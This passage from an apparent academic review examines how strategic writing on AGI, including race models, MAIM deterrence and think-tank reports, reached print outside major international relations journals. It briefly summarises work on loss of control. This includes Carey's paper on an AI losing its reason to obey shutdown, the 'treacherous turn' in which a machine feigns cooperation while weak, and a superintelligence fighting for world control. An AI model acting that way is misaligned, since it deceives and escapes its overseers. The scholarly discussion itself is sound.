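*AI and Society*, founded in 1987, covers the social side of information technology. Its published aims mention existential risk from new sciences, and its editors welcome authors from the humanities, social sciences, arts and computing. A full-length article needs a theoretical, methodological, conceptual or philosophical foundation, so a purely conceptual paper is acceptable. The journal's Open Forum section, which is also peer reviewed, takes "strategic ideas" as well as research. In the *Notes for Reviewers*, the editors ask for an "over the horizon" view and say that papers may challenge existing orthodoxies. A paper on AGI without historical cases fits this description far better than the guidelines of *International Security*.

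In the same notes, however, the editors also ask referees to check whether the author has applied the proposed method in a practical setting and evaluated the findings. No paper on superintelligence could pass that test, so referees probably treated the question as relevant only to some papers. The aims date from about 2023 and the notes are undated, so referees in 2016 may have had different instructions.

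*Global Policy* is closer to IR. Its *Editorial Statement* (2014) lists six main subjects, beginning with "globally relevant risks and collective action problems". It names international relations among the journal's core fields, along with economics and international law, but invites work from well beyond them, including short surveys of subjects such as nanotechnology, bioethics and outer space. Writing about risk almost always involves discussing things that haven't happened, so the lack of a precedent was less of a handicap here.

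*Futures* covers the medium and long-term futures of societies, technology and humanity, and welcomes work that falls between disciplines or outside them, according to a guide to journals from CIRAD, a French research institute. With that scope, the journal would have almost nothing to publish if its editors rejected all forecasting. In 2022 it published a paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone that distinguished several degrees of transformative AI by how far each would change society.

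Two computer science societies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery, held their first conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans in February 2018. They listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" as topics in the call for papers, alongside fairness and the future of work. Papers could be up to six pages long, plus references, and review was single-blind. Authors could choose to publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, so a political scientist could have presented a paper on AGI there and still submitted it to an IR journal that refuses previously published work.

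Loss of control fits badly into IR, but it was an ordinary technical topic at this conference. The programme (AAAI/ACM, 2018) includes Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", about how programmers' errors could remove an AI system's reason to obey a shutdown instruction. The conference opened with a public panel on the arrival and consequences of superhuman intelligence.

### A race between teams

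The best-known strategic paper from these outlets is a short mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. They issued it as an eight-page technical report from Bostrom's institute, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016. The model works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
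2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

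When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but its AI would work only 90% of the time, so its payoff would fall to about 0.49. So both teams take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

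When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium level of safety for a team with capability *x* is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is *x*/2. A weak team takes few precautions because it will probably lose, so the danger of its own AI seldom affects it. The more capable team always wins. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

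Finally, suppose everyone knows everything. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. The leader takes just enough care that the follower could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and so has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Over all possible leads, the risk averages 5/12, or about 42%.

The table gives this example and three others from the same equations.

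| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, complete ignorance is always safest. In the first two rows, the risk is highest when teams can see each other's capabilities. In the third row, where skill counts for less, even the most capable team cuts corners if it can't see how far ahead it is, so showing it that it has a comfortable lead reduces the risk.

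This result should have interested IR scholars. In the bargaining model, hidden information is one cause of war, so inspections and openness usually seem desirable. In the race model, two hostile and closely matched rivals become more reckless once they can see how close they are. Both claims could be true, in which case inspections would make war less likely and an accident more likely. Kreps's 2025 argument that a race would be safer if governments could see each other's test results is incomplete without an answer to this possibility.

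The model leaves out most of what states do. Its teams can't negotiate, spy, sabotage or attack, and the team with the highest score always wins. The safest case also requires that teams not know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption as close to the state of AI research at the time, since people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was reasonable in 2013, but it poorly describes companies that now measure every new system against their rivals'. The model shows that openness about capabilities can backfire, but not how likely that is in a real race.

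### Openness and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which *Global Policy* published in 2017 after it appeared as a technical report in 2016, examined whether developers should share their work. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term, but found the long-term effects harder to judge. Sharing safety techniques and goals still looked helpful, but sharing source code and scientific results might bring competitors so close together that none could risk a safety measure that caused delay.

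The race model shows how this could happen, although Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose both teams have full information, *e* = 1, and the leader is 0.8 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If shared code cuts the lead to 0.4, the risk rises to 60%. But shared code also makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the technology, so it reduces the risk of dominance while raising the risk of an accident.

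For Bostrom, how quickly to develop advanced AI depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today may benefit from getting it sooner, for instance because it could cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live has less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a permanent catastrophe. IR journals publish ethical theory, but a paper on strategy built around this distinction would have puzzled many referees in security studies.

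International relations scholars were familiar with the subject. Bostrom treated the spread of AI as partly a choice, which a company or government could make well or badly. A year later, Horowitz explained it mainly by who develops AI and what it costs. A referee who knew both literatures could have pointed out what each article lacked that the other had.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2019, is more ambitious and has less to do with AI. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is "easy nukes", atomic bombs that anyone can make from common materials. Another is a "safe first strike", in which a state can destroy its rival's weapons by attacking first, so each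 side has reason to attack before the other does. Bostrom thought a civilisation could protect itself only through very effective policing within states and much stronger global governance. He recognised that both carry serious dangers and did not recommend them outright.

IR scholars know the safe first strike well, since secure nuclear arsenals are supposed to prevent it. They have also argued for decades about whether anything could replace international anarchy. Bostrom writes a good deal about why stronger global governance might be needed but much less about how rival states would come to accept it, and an IR referee would probably have asked for more on the second question.

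### The rhetoric of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worried about the way people had begun to talk. Politicians, companies and the press were increasingly describing AI as a race. Some of this reflected real events, such as competition for a small pool of talented researchers and China's announced aim of leading the world in AI. But the two Cambridge researchers thought the language was risky in itself. They distinguished three dangers:

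- Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing, for example by making governments suspicious of each other.
- A real race can tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and can raise the risk of conflict, whether or not anyone wins.
- A victory would bring dangers of its own, because of the power it would give the winner.

They wanted governments and researchers to present AI instead as a shared priority for the good of the world, and to cooperate on systems whose failure could cost lives.

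Of all these papers, this one would have been the easiest to turn into an IR article. It needs no assumption about when AGI will arrive, and its evidence consists of public speeches and national strategies. Its central point is that beliefs about a race can be dangerous whether or not they are true, which is close to what Mueller argued in the RAND collection seven years later. But an IR referee would have wanted evidence that talk of a race changes what governments do, perhaps from past arms races or an experiment on officials, and the paper had no room for this in its five pages.

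*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the conference's award for best paper. Like every other paper presented there, it had a ten-minute slot, including questions, though a 20-minute discussion followed each group of four talks.

### A peace treaty for a superintelligence

One may object that these outlets took papers on AGI because their standards were lower, and so let through weak reasoning about international politics. The best example is *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper 2022), an Open Forum article in *AI and Society*. It warns that a state might use a superintelligence to fight for control of the world, or that the superintelligence might fight for control on its own behalf. To address both dangers, it proposes a treaty in which states promise not to declare or wage war on each other. The treaty would come into force once 40 countries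 had ratified it, and a companion convention would ban AGI and superintelligence as weapons.

Carayannis and Draper use IR theory to explain why anyone would obey the treaty. They draw on the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied American and British archives to find out why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. Mantilla found a mixture of self-interest and social pressure. American officials worried about public opinion, and British officials thought a civilised state should take the lead. Carayannis and Draper first apply this explanation to states. This is reasonable, because if enough governments signed the treaty, others might join to avoid looking like outcasts.

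They then apply it to the superintelligence. They suggest that the machine might hesitate to break the treaty because it feared stigma for its country and itself, or because it saw the treaty as proof that humanity values peace. They write that even an AI system built by North Korea might be given "pause for thought".

Mantilla's evidence can't support this step because it concerns officials who cared what other governments and their own voters thought of them. Carayannis and Draper repeat Bostrom's point that a superintelligence need not share any human values, and wanting to be well thought of is a human value. They also describe the treacherous turn, in which a machine might pretend to care while it was weak and stop once it was strong. They admit that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if the machine sees the world as a pure realist would. Yet they conclude that the treaty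 is probably the only social measure that could dissuade a superintelligence from a war for global domination.

The part about states has gaps too, and an IR specialist would have noticed them quickly:

- In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of policy. The Second World War began 11 years later. The article doesn't discuss the pact, though it is the obvious precedent.
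- Carayannis and Draper say that the United Nations could enforce the treaty under Article 2 of its Charter. Article 2 sets out principles. The Security Council's powers of enforcement are in a later chapter, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto their use.
- They cite the ban on biological weapons as a fairly successful treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

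They also expect the treaty to help by making countries more open with each other. In the race model, published in the same journal six years earlier, openness about capabilities can make matters worse if the countries remain hostile. They might reply that the treaty would also reduce hostility, but they don't work out whether it would do so enough.

The treaty may still be a good idea because it might reduce ordinary wars, and Carayannis and Draper mostly claim only that it would "constrain" the danger. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) had also circulated a draft and invited comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. The forum was a sensible place to seek comments on superintelligence, but not on the Geneva Conventions.

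One weak article is not enough to conclude that review at *AI and Society* was generally weak, and the journal also published Goldstein's much more careful paper on war between people and AI. The editors accepted the treaty paper only 52 days after receiving it, but that speed is little evidence of weak review either. The journal's median time to a first decision was nine days in 2023, the same as the figure for *Security Studies*. The treaty paper is an example of what can go wrong when an author borrows a theory from one field and publishes it in another.

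### Who the referees were

These journals, like IR journals, keep referees' names confidential, so the referees' fields have to be inferred from how editors chose them. *AI and Society* asks authors to propose reviewers, and authors who worked on AI risk would naturally have suggested other people who did. The 2018 conference had separate programme chairs for AI, jobs, law and philosophy. The organisers had listed politics among the disciplines they needed, but IR had no chair, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* ended up in a session on law.

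The group of people involved was also small. Cave sat on the conference's programme committee, although conferences normally keep members from handling their own submissions. Huw Price, the philosophy chair, had co-founded the Cambridge centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked. Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussions about the race model in 2013. The sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both of which exist largely because of concern about such risks. New fields often begin this way, and the first nuclear strategists also knew each other. But authors and referees who share assumptions are unlikely to question them, and the same was true of referees who had set AGI aside.

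*Global Policy* only partly fits this pattern. Members of its editorial board act as referees, and many of its authors work on international politics. Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry, two of the most prominent IR scholars in the United States, endorsed the journal in its editorial statement. An IR specialist may well have refereed one or both of Bostrom's articles. If so, someone in the discipline judged that work on superintelligence deserved publication, though in a journal that counts for less in an IR career than the leading six.

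The authors had little reason to mind. Most worked at research institutes devoted to the long-term future, and they wanted a refereed version that others could cite. Other writers on AI risk did cite it. Carayannis and Draper, for example, use Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's three dangers to define their own problem. They also cite IR scholars freely, and take from Horowitz the idea that the first state with AGI might lock in its supremacy permanently. That idea is one of the few remarks on AGI in Horowitz's article, which otherwise sets the subject aside.

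### Back into IR

Citations in the other direction were less common, but there were some. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and build directly on the race model. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, a well-regarded IR journal outside the six leading ones, later published their article. One case can't show how common such citations are, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that IR scholars had "largely neglected" races for powerful new technologies, which suggests they found few other examples.

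The main change was to let luck affect who wins. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas in the revised model a lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.5 ahead has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance when it is 10. This changes the original model's most striking result. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close abandon their precautions. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In all others, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

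In another model, a closer race isn't always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version, a larger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the original race model, a larger gap never raises the risk when capabilities are public. So two of the original conclusions, about information and about the size of a lead, depended on assumptions that Armstrong and colleagues had made. Referees who worked on arms races might have asked about those assumptions in 2016.

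Robert Trager, who worked on both later models, was a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and his co-authors recast the teams as states, related the model to Fearon's work on bargaining and the literature on arms races, and added examples from the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme. They presented the work at the American Political Science Association's 2021 meeting, but they also had ties to AI risk research, because Open Philanthropy, a large funder in that field, gave them money. The race model's 2013 report has seven references, none to work in IR.

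## Policy magazines and think tanks since 2023

The best-known strategic writing on AGI since 2023 appeared in policy magazines, at think tanks or on its authors' own websites, without anonymous review. Within about three years, it had made AGI an ordinary subject of discussion in Washington. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Marine Corps University Press, says that until recently strategists and foreign policy experts could "chortle and snort" at AI futurists. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetimes.

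### From magazine essays to a research centre

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, *Foreign Affairs* published "The AI Power Paradox" by the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In October it published "The Path to AI Arms Control," in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the Cuban missile crisis, drew on nuclear history to urge the United States and China to start talking about AI. Both essays were about governing powerful AI in general.

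*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published on his own website in June 2024, shifted the emphasis to who would win the race to superintelligence. That September, *Foreign Policy* ran an essay on the coming "AGI presidency" by Ylli Bajraktari, who heads SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In a memo the following January, SCSP (2025) judged that American companies had better models but that China was better organised to pursue AGI. In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI.

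RAND had meanwhile started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which produced the collection with Perry World House in September 2025. A conference followed in Philadelphia in October (Perry World House, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, 2025). The initiative has since become a permanent centre. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its staff have run hundreds of simulations of the "day after" AGI for officials, company leaders and academics. The Federation of American Scientists (January 2026) described a meeting on AGI at which two members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment discussed possible loss of control, a subject IR scholars had mostly set aside.

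OpenAI entered the debate on 6 February 2026 with *AI and International Security*, for which Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security. They ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old pace, and the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

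This vividly shows why the speed of research matters to nuclear deterrence. But somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the oceans, and submarine designers could use the same AI. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary and one of the people interviewed, thought the effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed the technology. He compared forces that couldn't absorb it to a guest at a feast with a wired-up jaw.

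In April 2026, RAND added a strategy for surviving the arrival of AGI, and four months later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI*. Of all these works, the CNAS report is the closest to the conditional paper that might have passed a journal's screening. It supposes that AGI exists or is imminent, without forecasting when it will arrive, and examines five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval.

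CNAS concludes that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet a guiding goal for China's AI researchers, as it is for Silicon Valley. If so, talk of a race may exaggerate how hard China is trying to build AGI. CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation", a description few authors would use in a submission to *International Security*.

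### Who decides what appears

A magazine editor who thinks a subject is neglected can commission an article and publish it within weeks, whereas the editors of *International Security* rarely seek out articles on a topic. This gives magazines an advantage with a new subject, but their editors have to know whom to ask, and the circle of possible writers has been small. In July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* published "The Real AI Race" by Colin Kahl and Mitre, and its website published "America Should Assume the Worst About AI" by Chorev and Predd (2025). Mitre and Predd also edited the RAND collection. Another contributor to the magazine, Sebastian Mallaby, is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which publishes *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote about an "AI trilemma" of competition with China, national security and public anxiety, and a CFR discussion later took up the trilemma.

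*Foreign Affairs* has printed more than one view, however. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht 2026) discusses the many countries that competition between the United States and China could leave behind. Winter-Levy was one of the two analysts who had argued that nuclear deterrence would survive AI.

RAND and Perry World House commissioned the papers in their 2025 collection. Four of the six contributors (Kreps, Fearon, Vaynman and Volpe) were professors who work on international relations. In a footnote, Mitre and colleagues say they checked the spelling and lightly edited the papers for consistency and readability, but otherwise present them "as submitted". RAND says in the opening pages that its research publications go through an "exacting quality-assurance process". Both statements could be true if reviewers read the papers and asked for no changes, but a reader can't tell whether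 anyone challenged the arguments.

The editors also let each author choose a definition of AGI, so Fearon could count today's language models as AGI while Kreps, in the same volume, expected AGI in 15 to 30 years. This was a sensible way to get several scholars to write quickly, but a journal's referees would probably have asked each of them to explain why their definition suited their argument.

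RAND's longer research reports get more scrutiny. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025) names two reviewers, an economist at Northwestern University and one at RAND. Readers can therefore judge the reviewers' expertise, which they can't do when review is anonymous. Both were well suited to check the report's mathematical model, but neither is an IR scholar.

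In the model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that gets AGI first benefits more. If that advantage outweighs the risks of haste, both accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues call the model "mathematically neutral". An IR referee would probably have objected to the phrase, because the model assumes that AGI will certainly arrive and that exactly one country will develop it, and both assumptions are among the main points in dispute. Unlike the 2013 race model, it draws on IR research about arms races and the security dilemma.

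CNAS relies partly on informal comments on its reports. In a November 2025 report, it thanks 12 people for suggestions on earlier drafts (CNAS 2025). Four or five journal articles together usually have that many referees, but probably none of the 12 had a referee's power to stop publication.

### The donors

RAND names eight donors behind its AGI initiative. Three of them, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, are well known for funding work on the risks of AI. Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Cambridge centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked. Open Philanthropy lists a gift of $10.5 million for several RAND programmes and another of $6 million for the RAND centre that housed the initiative, both under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025.

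RAND replies that its donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". Open Philanthropy also let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the two larger gifts. RAND does not depend on any one donor. Its *How We're Funded* counts more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and says that American and allied governments, international organisations, universities and other nonprofits sponsor most of its research.

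RAND's publications support the claim that donors did not dictate findings. Fearon's chapter rejects the most dramatic version of the argument for dominance. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which used philanthropic money from the same centre, argues that national security circles are wrong to picture a sprint to AGI and should prepare for a long contest over who uses AI most widely. Donors who dictated conclusions would probably not have funded a paper that argued this.

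But RAND's statement is about findings, and donors can have more effect on which questions get studied. Someone at a centre for the geopolitics of AGI can conclude that AGI will matter less than people think, but would find it awkward to conclude that nobody should study it. Without the gifts, RAND would probably have produced much less on the subject. Whether that is a distortion or a correction depends on whether AGI deserved the attention, which can't be judged from the donors' motives.

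OpenAI has a more direct interest, because it sells AI to governments. Pruet and colleagues conclude that strategists need better information from AI companies, much as the first nuclear strategists needed physicists. That is probably true, but it also gives OpenAI a role in strategic planning. Segal soon quoted their estimate that private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for CFR. In the same essay, Segal warns about the political power of the companies spending this money.

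### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the proposal that IR scholars and strategists have argued about most. It starts from the two main claims about advanced AI, that it could give one state dominance over others and that people could lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten rival states, so they have reason to stop a superintelligence project even without knowing which will happen.

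Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected states to sabotage dangerous AI projects. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from such projects. The three called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They also wanted governments to stabilise the arrangement by agreeing on limits, allowing inspections and making clear how they would escalate.

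On 13 March, about a week after the proposal appeared, RAND published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025). A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared the plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), drawing on an earlier study by Michael Mazarr. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it was a sympathetic critic. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

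**Would the threat deter anyone?** Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses much the same thing whether it stops its own project or has it sabotaged. To illustrate, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. If successful sabotage leaves the government *C* worse off than stopping would, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − *sC*. If *C* is zero, racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work. The table shows how large *C* must be to deter the government.

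| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Extra cost needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 100 |
| 75% | More than 33 |
| 90% | More than 11 |
| 99% | More than 1 |

*C* is not really zero, because a government that stops short of superintelligence keeps its data centres and can use them for ordinary AI, whereas bombing would destroy them. But MIRI doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project. If sabotage's chance of success is well below 90%, the attacker has to threaten broader punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which raises the risk of a larger war.

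Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some governments might race to build superintelligence despite the threat of attack. They argue that the threat would still be useful because these governments would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. A government that feared losing control of its own system would also value superintelligence less, and so be easier to deter.

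**Could a rival tell when to act?** Hendrycks and Khoja set the threshold for action at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this threshold is too late, because a rival would have very little time to respond, and too vague, because AI takes over research gradually. One critic suggested that a recursion might take days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

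They also argue that a vague threat can still work. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone notices a power cut, while automated research inside a company's data centre can go unnoticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this objection. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see.

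Writers disagree about whether sabotage could stop a rival's AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND team's view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Delay may be enough for a rival that only needs to catch up, but not for one that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

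Mazarr doubts that MAIM would make war less likely. His best argument is that it reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace was fairly stable under MAD because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to prepare to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede the difference. They compare their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That may be right, but it makes MAIM sound more like a set of rules for a dangerous situation than a source of stability.

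The disagreement affects how governments should protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want governments to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a serious escalation. Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and defend their projects so that a first strike would fail, and to promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Its strategy would help the United States survive whatever happened during the AI race, rather than win the race or slow it.

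*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very well defended against hacking and secret sabotage, a frightened rival would have only missiles left to use against them. Mazarr's approach works best if superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects, because no government would then face a sudden choice between attacking and accepting defeat. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a lagging state has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI build up slowly, but much more if they come in a jump.

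In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at an AI policy think tank, gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, Delaney estimated a 60% chance that China would use sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, since 50% at each step gives 12.5% and 80% gives 51%. Earlier, Delaney and Peter Wildeford had been more plainly sceptical in an essay that Wildeford called *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

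CNAS has since recommended that American officials run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises them to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. An established think tank was recommending a version of the idea within 18 months of its appearance in a self-published paper.

### What referees might have changed

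If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had submitted the proposal to *International Security* in March 2025 and the editors had accepted it at the first attempt, it would have appeared between November 2025 and January 2026. By then the critics had published their objections and Hendrycks and Khoja had replied. Mazarr and Karl Mueller, who wrote two of the main responses, are the sort of experts a journal would have asked to review the proposal, so in effect it received expert review in public after publication.

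Referees could have required changes that critics could only suggest. Delaney notes that several responses confused the claim that states will sabotage each other with the claim that this would be good. A referee would probably have asked for a clearer separation of the two. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja explained that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching device, an explanation that would have helped many readers in March.

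An IR referee would also have asked about earlier preventive attacks. A 2011 article by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer in *International Security* argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. If sabotage has the same effect on AI, it could drive research where rivals can't see it. Osirak is only an analogy, but it is better evidence than an invented comparison with MAD.

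A careful referee might also have caught a slip in Delaney's arithmetic. Delaney counts the second step as true only if sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, so the first two steps give a 42% chance of such a delay. Delaney instead puts that chance at 25%, which is the figure for the stronger conclusion that the United States would back down.

Public criticism has other weaknesses. *AI Frontiers* published both Hendrycks's reply and one of the critiques. He edits the magazine and his centre funds it, so he had authority over the outlet in which he was defending the proposal. The magazine discloses this and deserves some credit for printing a critic. A junior researcher who wanted a job in AI policy might also hesitate to sign a criticism of Schmidt, who funds a good deal of work in the field. An anonymous referee would not have that worry. Magazines also allow informality that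 a referee would not, such as Mazarr quoting ChatGPT's summary of his own strategy and adding "Nicely said" near the end of his essay.

Peer review might also have prevented the debate. *Security Studies* excludes work that is mainly about policy, and referees at other journals might have called the proposal speculative. Scholars of deterrence would then have had nothing to respond to. Anyone can now read their objections, which would have stayed in a journal's files if referees had raised them.

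### Dissent within the same institutions

CNAS has published sharp criticism of the whole subject. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which CNAS reposted on 30 July 2025, praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI plan. It called AGI an arbitrary term without a clear definition and argued that the government should focus on how people use AI. It also suggested that alarming headlines bring AI companies more users and revenue. That December, CNAS reposted a commentary from The Dispatch (2025) that called for humility on the grounds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Eight months later, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*.

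Think tanks usually let their staff disagree, and the two positions are partly compatible, since a government can plan for AGI as a possibility without making it the aim of its AI policy. The objection about definitions is harder to answer. *Superpowers and AGI* loosely defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, and CNAS warns that officials might not be able to tell when either country had reached it.

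Perry World House published Lindsay's attack on AGI talk alongside the report on its conference. Lindsay wrote that the excitement was "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) tried to move the polarised camps towards practical work on keeping relations between rivals stable and leaving people with real control over their lives.

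Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has also argued against the focus on AGI. In August 2025, five months after the paper came out, he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* noted at the time. The two views are compatible, since superintelligence could be dangerous and companies could still be paying too much attention to building it. But a reader who saw only one of the pieces would have a poor idea of what Schmidt thought.

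## Whether the journals filtered hype or missed something important

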